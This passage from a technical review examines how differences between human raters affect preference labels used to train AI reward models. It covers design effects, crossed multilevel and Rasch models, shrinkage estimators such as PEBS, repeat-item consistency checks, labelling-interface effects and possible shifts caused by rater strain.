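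No study appears to have applied anchoring to preference labels. For length, a plausible anchor would be the predicted probability that people in general would choose the longer answer in each pair. In the two-team example, an accurate prediction would average 65% for the coding pairs and 45% for the conversations, which would leave no difference to attribute to the raters. The prediction would have to come from a model trained on other people's labels, because a reward model trained on the same raters' labels would build their tastes into the anchor. PRISM poses a harder problem, because a participant who likes detail may also write prompts that call for it. Removing the effect of the prompts would then remove some of the effect of the participant's taste.

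Individual labels are also so noisy that even a perfect prediction in the two-team example would have a correlation of only 0.20 with them, and *The anchoring method* suggests through simulations that strong correlations are important. The model also assumes that the data follow a bell curve, which yes-or-no labels do not. Before anyone relies on anchoring elsewhere, it seems worth testing on a dataset with random assignment, where researchers could hide the randomised part and then check the answer against it.

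### Dividing 60,000 labels among raters

Suppose a developer can pay for 60,000 labels and ρ is 0.04. If 100 raters give 600 labels each, the design effect is 1 + 599 × 0.04, or about 25, and the effective sample size is about 2,400. If 1,000 raters give 60 labels each, the design effect is about 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 17,900, more than seven times as large.

The reason is the ceiling of k/ρ mentioned earlier, which follows from dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m:

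effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = k / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m approaches zero, so the effective sample size cannot exceed 2,500 with 100 raters or 25,000 with 1,000. The 100 raters are already close to their limit, so doubling their labels to 120,000 would raise the effective sample size by only about 50.

These figures assume that no two raters judge the same pair. Overlap has a cost because labels on the same pair also resemble each other. If r raters judge each pair and each label has a correlation of ρ_pair with others on that pair, the design effect becomes

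1 + (m − 1)ρ + (r − 1)ρ_pair

The 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors implies a ρ_pair of roughly 0.45. The table uses that value for 1,000 raters with 60 labels each.

| Raters per pair | Distinct pairs | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 3.4 | 17,900 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 4.3 | 14,100 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 7.4 | 8,100 |
| 1,000 (full crossing) | 60 | 453 | 130 |

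Full crossing doesn't work for this purpose because it covers only 60 pairs. A mixture of shared and unshared pairs reduces the effective sample size much less. If each rater judges 54 pairs that nobody else sees and 6 that nine others also judge, the effective sample size is about 15,900, and the developer still has 600 pairs with ten judgements each.

The number of raters also limits the precision of any estimate of ρ itself. A rough calculation shows why the estimates from 30 to 40 interviewers in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* were unstable. With 35 interviewers, 50 interviews each and a true ρ of 0.01, the standard error is about 0.007, so an estimate of 0 or 0.02 would not be surprising. More labels per rater help only up to a point. If the true ρ were 0.04 and 40 raters shared the 60,000 labels, the standard error would be about 0.009,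 compared with about 0.0025 for 1,000 raters.

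## Fitting a multilevel model to preference labels

Subtracting chance variation from the spread of raters' averages, as in the worked example, gives a usable estimate of ρ for one feature. The method becomes awkward when raters label different numbers of pairs, when some pairs would divide any group of people, or when raters differ over both length and formatting. A multilevel model handles all three problems in one regression by estimating the variation between raters and between items alongside the fixed effects.

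### Crossed effects for raters and pairs

The simplest model has no rater terms. Let y be 1 if the longer answer wins and 0 otherwise, and let μ be the log-odds that y is 1. If the longer answer wins 55% of the time, μ is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The next step gives every rater i and every pair p a departure from that average:

log-odds(y_ip = 1) = μ + u_i + v_p, with u_i ~ N(0, τ²) and v_p ~ N(0, ω²)

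A positive u_i means rater i chooses longer answers more often than most raters do. A positive v_p means raters in general favour the longer answer in pair p, perhaps because it is correct. Statisticians call these effects crossed, because each rater meets many pairs and each pair meets several raters. The software first estimates the variances, τ² and ω², and then works out the individual u_i. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people annotate hateful and offensive language, describes u_i as the baseline from which each annotator starts. It recommends considering such terms even for less subjective tasks.

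On this scale the intraclass correlation is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + π²/3)

The formula appears in *Sufficient Sample Size and Power in Multilevel Ordinal Logistic Regression Models*. The constant π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. The logistic model is equivalent to assuming that the rater picks the longer answer whenever a hidden score, μ + u_i + v_p plus a random disturbance with that distribution, is above zero. If pairs also vary, ω² is added to the denominator.

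In the worked example, raters' rates of choosing the longer answer had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Near 55%, one unit of log-odds is about 25 percentage points, so the same raters have a τ of 0.4, and ρ is 0.16 / (0.16 + 3.29), or about 0.05. This figure describes hidden scores, while the earlier figure of 0.04 describes recorded choices, which are a coarser measurement. The lower figure is the right one for the design effect of a percentage. At 67 comparisons per rater, it gives a design effect of 3.7, while the higher figure, which the software reports, would give 4.1.

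*Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion for sample size calculations*, a paper on malaria trials, warns that the π²/3 formula suits only yes-or-no outcomes that could reflect an underlying continuous quantity, although most software reports it regardless. It is doubtful whether malaria infection meets this condition, but a preference is more likely to, since many raters record it on a graded scale.

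*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* fits this crossed model to its annotators' votes on pairs of stories. For overall preference, the annotator variances in the three match-ups were 0.22, 0.49 and 0.58, which imply ρ values of roughly 0.06, 0.13 and 0.15. These are far higher than is typical for survey interviewers, though the comparison is weak because it rests on seven students judging fiction.

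Including annotators in the model changed the study's conclusions. With its reasoning effort on automatic, OpenAI's GPT-5 won 60% of 140 votes against the older GPT-4o. If the votes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would be the winner. The multilevel model's interval is 43% to 78%, which includes 50%. Across all 18 comparisons, the number of significant preferences fell from 10 with a bootstrap that resampled only story pairs to five with the multilevel model.

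### Why leniency cancels and taste does not

Suppose rater i's private score for answer A is

s_i(A) = a_i + q(A) + t_i ℓ(A)

where a_i is the rater's general leniency, q(A) is quality as all raters see it, ℓ(A) is the answer's length, and t_i is the rater's taste for length. A choice between A and B depends on the difference:

s_i(A) − s_i(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + t_i [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]

A rater's leniency cancels out because it shifts the scores of both answers equally. A strict rater who would give two email replies 60 and 50 points makes the same choice as a generous one who would give them 80 and 70. A rater's taste for length remains in the model because it multiplies the difference in length between the two answers.

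Data on aesthetic judgements fit this account. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. When annotators chose between two items instead, their rankings agreed more closely with the group's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The improvement is modest, as expected if annotators also differ in taste.

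To measure tastes for several features at once, a researcher gives each rater a random slope on each feature:

log-odds(i prefers A to B) = v_p + Σ_k (β_k + b_ik) d_pk, with b_ik ~ N(0, τ_k²)

Here d_pk is the difference between A and B in feature k, β_k is the average taste for that feature, and b_ik is rater i's departure from the average. The earlier model is the special case in which A is always the longer answer and d is always 1. Using the actual difference lets a pair of answers with 300 and 40 words count for more than a pair with 60 and 55. If A is the answer on the left of the screen, the researcher can also add an intercept for each rater, which measures that rater's position bias.

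Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, fitted random slopes to PRISM. They measured 12 features of 29,347 answers, such as length, use of lists and headings, and refusal language, and modelled the differences between the scores a participant gave within one conversation. Taking differences removes the effect of a participant's leniency, as a pairwise choice does. Each slope had one component for the participant and another for the conversation, so a preference that appeared in only one conversation would not count as a lasting one.

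Length showed the largest stable differences between participants. Its average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation between participants of 0.17 (both in standard deviations of a participant's own scores). If the weights are normally distributed, about one participant in eleven would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. After correction for multiple tests, participants also differed reliably over refusal language, coherence, lists and headings, and the density of names and numbers. Relevance to the prompt had one of the largest average weights, but participants hardly differed over it (the estimated standard deviation was 0.002), so a feature can strongly affect the labels and still produce almost no lasting rater effect.

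### Shrinkage

The model also yields an estimate of each rater's taste, and this is where small workloads do the most harm. Suppose a rater made 10 comparisons and chose the longer answer eight times. A true rate of 80% is possible, but so is a true rate of 60% and some luck. Shrinkage combines the rater's own estimate with the group average:

shrunken estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

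V is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate. On the log-odds scale, it is about 1 / (0.2475n) for n comparisons and a rate near the 55% average. With τ = 0.4, a rater with 10 comparisons has V = 0.40 and a weight of about 0.28, while a rater with 67 has V = 0.06 and a weight of about 0.73. An observed rate of 80% shrinks to about 63% for the first rater and about 74% for the second.

The weight follows from minimising the expected squared error, which has two parts:

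error = w²V + (1 − w)²τ²

The first part is noise from the rater's own estimate, and the second is the error from ignoring how the rater differs from the group. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, w = τ² / (τ² + V). For the rater with 10 comparisons, the error is 0.40 with the raw estimate (w = 1), 0.16 with the group average (w = 0) and 0.11 with the best weight. The raw estimate has a larger error than the group average until the rater has about 25 comparisons.

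Shrinkage can't add information that the labels lack. Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's slopes separately from two random halves of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulated participants whose tastes for length differed by the fitted amount produced a correlation of 0.04, so the low correlation in the real data does not contradict the finding that stable differences exist. PRISM has a median of six conversations per participant, which is enough to estimate how widely tastes vary but not to identify each person's tastes.

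### Rating scales and Rasch models

Some judgements use a scale with ordered categories, such as 1 to 5, instead of a choice between two options. The usual extension for these keeps the hidden score and adds thresholds. A score below the first threshold becomes a 1, a score between the first and second becomes a 2, and so on. The software estimates the thresholds along with the rater and item effects, so the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 can differ in size. The same approach suits graded preference labels, so developers need not reduce them to two options. Its main weakness is that all raters normally share one set of thresholds, which is clearly wrong when some annotators use the extremes for 10% of their scores and others for 81%.

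Leniency no longer cancels when each answer receives its own rating, so the model has to estimate it. Educational testers have long done this with Rasch models. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain a version called the many-facet Rasch model, using a hate speech corpus in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about each of the comments they saw. For comment n, question i and rater j, the model is

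log [P(category k) / P(category k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − c_k

where θ_n is how hateful the comment is, δ_i is how hard it is to agree with the question, α_j is the rater's severity, and c_k is the threshold for category k. Agreeing that a comment is disrespectful takes less than agreeing that it calls for genocide, so the second question has a higher δ. A severe rater needs more evidence before choosing a more hateful category. If the other terms add up to 0.5, a rater with a severity of 0 has odds of 1.65 of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories, and a rater with a severity of 1 has odds of 0.61.

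Because the model has a separate term for severity, a comment that happened to be rated by three severe raters need not look milder than it is. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this family of models to the human labels used to evaluate AI. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits nearly the same equation to ratings of summaries, separately for human raters and for language models acting as raters.

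Unlike most modellers, Rasch practitioners treat a poor fit as a fault in the questions or the raters, and correct those instead of the model. The hate speech corpus, for example, reduced its genocide question from five categories to two because raters did not use the five in a consistent order. High agreement does not rule out this fault. When Sachdeva and Boudol gave the questions to nine language models, the models agreed closely about violence even though their thresholds for that question were out of order.

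A more serious limit of the basic Rasch model for preference training is that it has no term for a rater's taste. Its only rater parameter is severity, which cancels when the rater chooses between two responses. The model therefore suits safety ratings better than preference labels.

### PEBS: correcting each rater's use of the scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested how much shrinkage improves predictions of individual raters' scores. (The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage.) Raj first turned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, into a reward model by training it on the pooled preferences in PRISM. Each rater j then received a personal conversion from reward to score:

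score = α_j × reward + β_j + noise

The offset β_j is a rater's leniency, and the slope α_j is the number of points their score rises for each unit of reward. Raj estimated both for the 1,394 participants with at least six scores, shrank the estimates toward the group averages, and used them to predict scores left out of the fit. The error in the table is the root mean squared error of these predictions, in points on PRISM's 100-point scale.

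| Conversion from reward to score | Prediction error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | baseline |
| Each rater's own, without shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Each rater's own, with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain came from leniency. Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrunken slopes alone by 0.74%. Offsets reduced the error even when Raj scrambled the rewards, because knowing that someone scores generously helps predict their next score whatever the answer is. The estimated offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Part of that spread may not be leniency, because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and some may have received answers that the reward model scored too low.

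The improvement was 8.58% when the test left out random scores, but only 5.88% when it left out whole conversations, probably because scores from the same conversation help to predict each other. On the stricter test, which left out whole conversations, a rival method that sorts raters into learned types did better, at 8.13%.

Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the predicted favourite matches the rater's, was 68.34% with the personal conversions and 68.34% without them. Raj proves that it could not have changed. If α_j is positive, then multiplying every reward by α_j and adding β_j leaves the answers in the same order, so the predicted favourite is always the same answer. (One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, which did not affect the result.)

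This limits what PEBS can do for preference training, which relies mainly on which answer won. Chen and colleagues tried a correction that can reorder answers because it gives each participant personal weights on length and other features. It changed pair accuracy by −0.02 percentage points from a baseline of 65.8% (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.14). The likely obstacle was the small number of conversations per person. A more flexible model of the average participant, which used no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

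Raj does report benefits beyond score prediction. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the median pair barely changed. Raj attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets. This explanation is hard to follow, because a rater's offset cancels when one of their scores is subtracted from another. In a reinforcement learning test, training on uncorrected rewards collapsed once the model had drifted far enough from its starting point, while training on corrected rewards did not.

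Raj also relabelled the preference pairs with corrected rewards and trained new models on the result. Accuracy on pairs from unseen participants rose by 8.8 percentage points for one base model and 12.9 for another. The correction doesn't change each rater's ranking of the answers, so uncorrected rewards should produce the same labels. The gain may therefore come from replacing people's noisy choices with more consistent labels from a reward model.

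On HelpSteer2, PEBS raised the prediction error by 171% with a reward model built on Llama-3-8B and by 110% with one built on Yi-1.5-34B. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. These failures are a reason for caution about combining PEBS with a poor reward model, but we learn little from them about differences between people. On PRISM and PluriHarms, which have data from real raters, PEBS improved predictions with three base models, including a smaller Llama model.

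The method also needs five scores per person to predict better than the shared conversion. With about three, it predicted worse. Without shrinkage, personal conversions needed 20 scores to match the shared conversion. Even in the full data, shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters and better for 71.9%. Predictions can worsen most for raters with few scores and unusual habits, and Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when their views matter to a decision.

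Raj's results suggest that demographic groups can't replace individual estimates of how raters use the scale. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the offsets and slopes. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was related to either, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets (η² = 0.018). Assuming equal numbers of men and women, that is a gap of about 3 points on the 100-point scale, compared with a standard deviation of 11 points between individuals. Raj did not test whether demographics predict which answers people prefer.

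### When the estimates can't be trusted

A multilevel model will usually produce estimates even when the data can't support them, often because too few raters judged the same items. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that no two PRISM participants rated the same item. With one label per pair, the model can't separate the pair effect v_p from the random disturbance in a single choice, so the estimate of ω² typically has a very large standard error or changes with the software's starting values. Even a modest amount of overlap can help considerably if it is concentrated on a few items. In the hate speech corpus, the original measurement scale relied on 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each, out of about 50,000 comments. *Whose Gold?* also describes MultiPref, a preference dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs, and notes that such datasets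 are scarce.

Having few raters is a separate problem, and it made the estimates of ρ from telephone surveys unstable. Even if a researcher knew the exact tastes of seven raters, the 95% confidence interval for the variance in the wider population would run from 0.4 to 4.9 times the estimate. The same applies to any subgroup, so a developer with 200 raters but only seven Hindi speakers knows very little about how much Hindi speakers' tastes vary. One symptom is that removing a single rater changes the estimate a lot.

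Small samples can also produce variance estimates of exactly zero, which software flags as a "singular" fit. As with the story pairs, a zero may only mean that there were too few data. If the estimated rater variance is zero, the shrinkage weight is also zero, and every rater is assigned the group average, as if they all had identical tastes.

The best protection is to simulate data with a known variance and check whether the method recovers it. Chen and colleagues generated 50 datasets in which raters' tastes for length varied as much as their model had estimated, and their test detected the variation in all 50. It gave false positives in 6 of 100 datasets simulated with no stable variation. However, a cruder estimator that relies on fewer assumptions gave a confidence interval for the length variance that included zero, so the evidence for stable tastes in PRISM depends on the model being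 roughly right.

A rater's apparent taste for a feature may also reflect the kind of prompts they write. In PRISM, participants rewarded length more when their own prompt was long and when the subject was controversial. Someone who habitually writes long prompts would therefore appear to have a strong personal taste for long answers, even if everyone else would want the same from those prompts. To detect this, an analyst can let the average taste for length depend on the type of prompt and see whether the variation between raters shrinks. When Chen and colleagues did so, the standard deviation between raters fell only from 0.171 to 0.165.

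The model may also assume the wrong distribution for the data. Raj derived a formula that predicts the gain from PEBS using a small pilot sample, and on four datasets of continuous or near-continuous scores it was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. For MultiPref, whose labels fall into five ordered categories, it predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the error to the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, which is a good reason to use an ordinal model for labels of this kind.

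## Telling stable views from inconsistency and working conditions

A multilevel model can show that raters differ, but not whether they differ because of lasting views, careless rating, different interpretations of "helpful" or fatigue at the end of a ten-hour shift. Telling these causes apart usually requires a second judgement from the same rater, or a record of the conditions under which they made the first.

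### Asking the same person twice

The simplest check is to show raters a pair they have already judged and count how often they choose the same answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does this with pairs of answers to participants' own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer was written with access to personal details about the participant. Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". This gap of 15 points could be chance, since its standard error is about 11 points. If it is real, developers who reduce graded labels to a binary signal are discarding information about which preferences are stable.

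Moral choices are somewhat more stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions, with six of the choices appearing twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when both patients had several points in their favour. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), individuals' consistency on controversial cases ranged from 100% down to 50%, the rate coin tosses would produce. Answers to familiar survey questions also vary. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), people repeated 80% of their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, after two weeks.

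A changed answer can reflect a change in how a person decides. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Noise alone would produce the same disagreement at any distance, so some participants were probably changing how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, but it is unclear whether they had thought the problem through or were getting bored. A developer would presumably want to keep the change if they had thought it through and ignore it if they were bored.

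The interval between ratings matters because a rater who remembers the first answer can repeat it. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Two of these compared different intervals, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) repeated a set of chatbot safety ratings after four months, with each rater giving about 10,000 answers per round. Of the 19 raters who took part both times, 11 contradicted themselves at least ten times, which could be trivial, but one did so 3,199 times, or on about a third of the answers.

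Some judgements are much more consistent when repeated. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rescored some pairs after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

### How noise distorts the estimate of rater variance

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own test. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks and did the same again two weeks later. They agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. (The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than usual.)

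The difference between those two rates contains the information a researcher needs. Suppose rater i has a probability p_i of answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question about an item on any given occasion. Two answers from rater i match with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)². Answers from raters i and j match with probability p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j). Averaging both over raters and subtracting gives

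agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p between raters

For offensive language, a task with two labels, the rates were 74.4% and 68.3%. The variance of p is therefore 0.061/2, or about 0.03, which is a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Treating every label as the rater's fixed opinion would instead give half the rate of disagreement between raters, 0.317/2, or about 0.16, which is five times too high. The 0.03 estimate is imprecise because there were only 16 raters, and it assumes that none of them remembered their first answers or changed their mind.

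Noise can also hide differences in taste. A rater who would choose the longer answer 70% of the time when paying attention, but who clicks at random on 40% of pairs, will choose it 62% of the time overall. Carelessness moves raters' rates toward 50%, so two raters with the same taste will seem to differ if one is more careful. Shrinkage doesn't correct this, because the group average has moved toward 50% too.

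Other noise lasts for a whole session. If a rater's habits shift from day to day with variance σ_s², and each rater works S sessions, then

variance of the raters' averages = σ_b² + σ_s²/S + σ_w²/m

Suppose lasting tastes have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and daily shifts have one of 6. If each rater works a single session, subtracting the last term leaves a variance of 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01, as in the earlier worked example. The estimated ρ would be 0.04, although lasting differences account for only 0.026 of it. Spreading the same labels over four sessions would lower the estimate to 0.03.

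For now, repeated items are better suited to measuring noise across a pool of raters than to explaining a dispute over one item. *Consistency is Key* proposes that raters who agree with themselves but not with others hold different views, while low agreement of both kinds suggests an ambiguous item or poor work. The paper tested this by having two researchers class the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classes did not explain the agreement rates. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, so the classes themselves may be unreliable.

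### What a 5% share of repeated items buys

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with each repeat at least 20 items after the original and preferably in another session. In its example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label. Repeating 5% adds 500 labels and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

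Each of those raters would have 100 repeats, so a consistency of 75% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20, the standard error is about 10 points, so the estimate is precise enough to detect most raters who answer at random but not to rank the others.

Raters for preference datasets often label far fewer items. If 1,000 raters give 60 labels each, repeating 5% yields only three repeats per person, far too few to judge any individual's consistency. But all 3,000 repeats together measure the pool's average consistency to within about 0.8 percentage points. If several raters judge each repeated pair, the developer can compare how often raters agree with themselves and with each other on those pairs, then use the formula above to separate lasting disagreement from noise.

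### Accidental repeats and reworded prompts

PRISM participants sometimes typed the same prompt more than once and received the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for these repeats and found 44 cases in which the participant's scores were 15 to 90 points apart. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

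The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the exchange gave people little reason to have an opinion. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which are opinions people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 91 for an answer that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

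These cases can't be used to estimate a base rate, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader figure of 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 similar ones can't be used either, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers, and in the rest the participant may have liked one answer more. The classification is also partly circular. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, but generic content was one of the criteria for that classification.

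Rewording a prompt tests whether a rater's judgement depends on the phrasing. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues took three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, and compared the harm scores that each rater gave to the two versions. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points on the 100-point scale. The share was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing the automatic shutdown, so a rater could reasonably consider them different.

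PluriHarms also has no word-for-word repeats, so some of the 16.7% may be ordinary inconsistency unrelated to wording. A better design would repeat some items exactly and reword others, so that researchers could attribute to wording only the changes beyond the rate seen with exact repeats.

The study reports that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In simulated votes by five raters, described in an appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 of 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of the raters could vote, and for 11 (7%) when only the less consistent half could. Together these come to 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flips the verdict for closer to 11% of prompts.

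No one rated a prompt twice for this analysis either. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations could therefore count as inconsistent. Raters in the more consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so filtering out inconsistent raters by this measure would remove many of the lenient ones and could introduce pool bias.

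Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in this measure, so a developer could not use them to screen raters for it. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that a test of ability might work better. People who did well on a pre-screening test had an average consistency score of 0.92 when they repeated judgements, compared with 0.45 for the others. But the paper also describes the first group as legal experts and the second as drawn from the general population, so expertise could explain the difference.

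### Different readings of the same criterion

Repeating items cannot reveal that raters interpret a criterion differently if each rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both raters would pass a consistency check, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values.

For ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol extend the Rasch model with a term μ_ij, which measures how much more severe or lenient rater j is on question i than on other questions. The term can also be used to compare groups. If one group is 0.2 units more severe than another on accuracy and politeness but 1.0 units more severe on helpfulness, the extra 0.8 is specific to helpfulness. They used the term to compare language models with human raters. The largest gaps suggested that the models read the most severe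 questions more literally than people did, but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

Comparing rankings is a cruder check. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four annotators' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but their rankings of the harm categories correlated at 0.99. This suggests they understood harm similarly but used the scale differently.

A rater's severity cancels out in pairwise choices, so the equivalent test is whether groups give different weight to features such as detail or warmth when asked which answer is more helpful. A difference wouldn't show whether the groups understand "helpful" differently or want different things. A developer could give a random half of each group a precise definition and see whether the gap between the groups narrows. Definitions are open to interpretation too, and Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend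 interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgements.

### The labelling screen

Software can produce differences that look like rater effects. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained offensive language or hate speech. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
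|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

In the last two layouts, raters applied each label less often when its question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain some of the differences between these layouts. The layout also affected how models trained on the labels predicted offensive language. Agreement between the models' predictions ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the model trained on one-screen labels differed most from the others. If two vendors used different layouts, someone comparing their raters could easily mistake the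 effect of the layout for a difference between the people.

The interface can also change the amount of noise. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts judged the movements of a simulated robot. With a tool for comparing groups of examples, they gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time than when comparing ordinary pairs, and their error rate was 10.8% instead of 12.8%.

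### Timestamps, workload and shared strain

Records of when people worked can reveal drift that agreement rates miss. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrastive phrasing in research papers, one of two annotators labelled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The items came in random order, so the drift was unlikely to create false differences between types of item. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) checks for practice effects by having people label the same texts before and after the main task, and uses submission times to estimate how long each text took.

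Timestamps can rarely explain why agreement between annotators varies. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement (a κ of 0.98) on tweets that all annotators labelled within the same minute, and a κ 33 points lower when their labels were more than a day apart. This could be because annotators' standards changed over time, or because those who labelled at the same time sat together and conferred.

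Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose the more worrying possibility that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse and suicide all day, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Raters at the same vendor share schedules, policies and material, so many could shift in the same direction. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels.

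Agreement checks would not detect a shift that strain causes in all raters. Suppose rested raters choose the more validating answer 60% of the time, and strain raises this to 75%. Agreement between two raters would rise from 52% to 62.5%, so the data would look more reliable. Repeating items would not reveal the shift either if raters gave both answers under the same strain.

Even a shift in only some of the labels would bias the average. If a fraction f of labels come from strained raters, and strain changes their probability of choosing a given response by δ, the average moves by fδ however many labels the developer buys. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair of responses that would have split raters evenly splits them 53–47, and the reward gap between the two grows from 0 to 0.12.

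Workload records would allow a test. With y equal to 1 when the rater chooses the more validating answer, a developer could add two terms to the crossed model:

log-odds(y_ip = 1) = μ + u_i + v_p + γh_ip + κe_ip

Here h_ip is the number of hours the rater has worked that day and e_ip is the share of distressing prompts among their last 50, both measured relative to the rater's own average. u_i captures the rater's lasting taste, so γ and κ describe changes within a person. Random ordering of prompts and breaks would help rule out other explanations, such as a vendor that saves difficult prompts for the evening. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

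Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One is that a rater's preference for validation grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content, which only companies with rater-level records can test. The other four concern trained models. For example, the pattern should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and nearly absent on factual questions. They plan a pilot on three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, to check whether they can measure the pattern reliably. The pilot cannot test how strain affects human raters, because GPT-4o judged the new answer pairs used in Tulu 3's preference training.

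## How much demographics and beliefs explain

Research on labels finds that demographic groups often differ in how they rate, but that demographics are a poor guide to how any one rater will rate. This matters because developers can't see a new rater's tastes in advance, but can ask for the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. If these accounted for most of the variation between raters, developers could easily recruit a balanced pool and spot missing viewpoints.

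### A significant difference can explain very little

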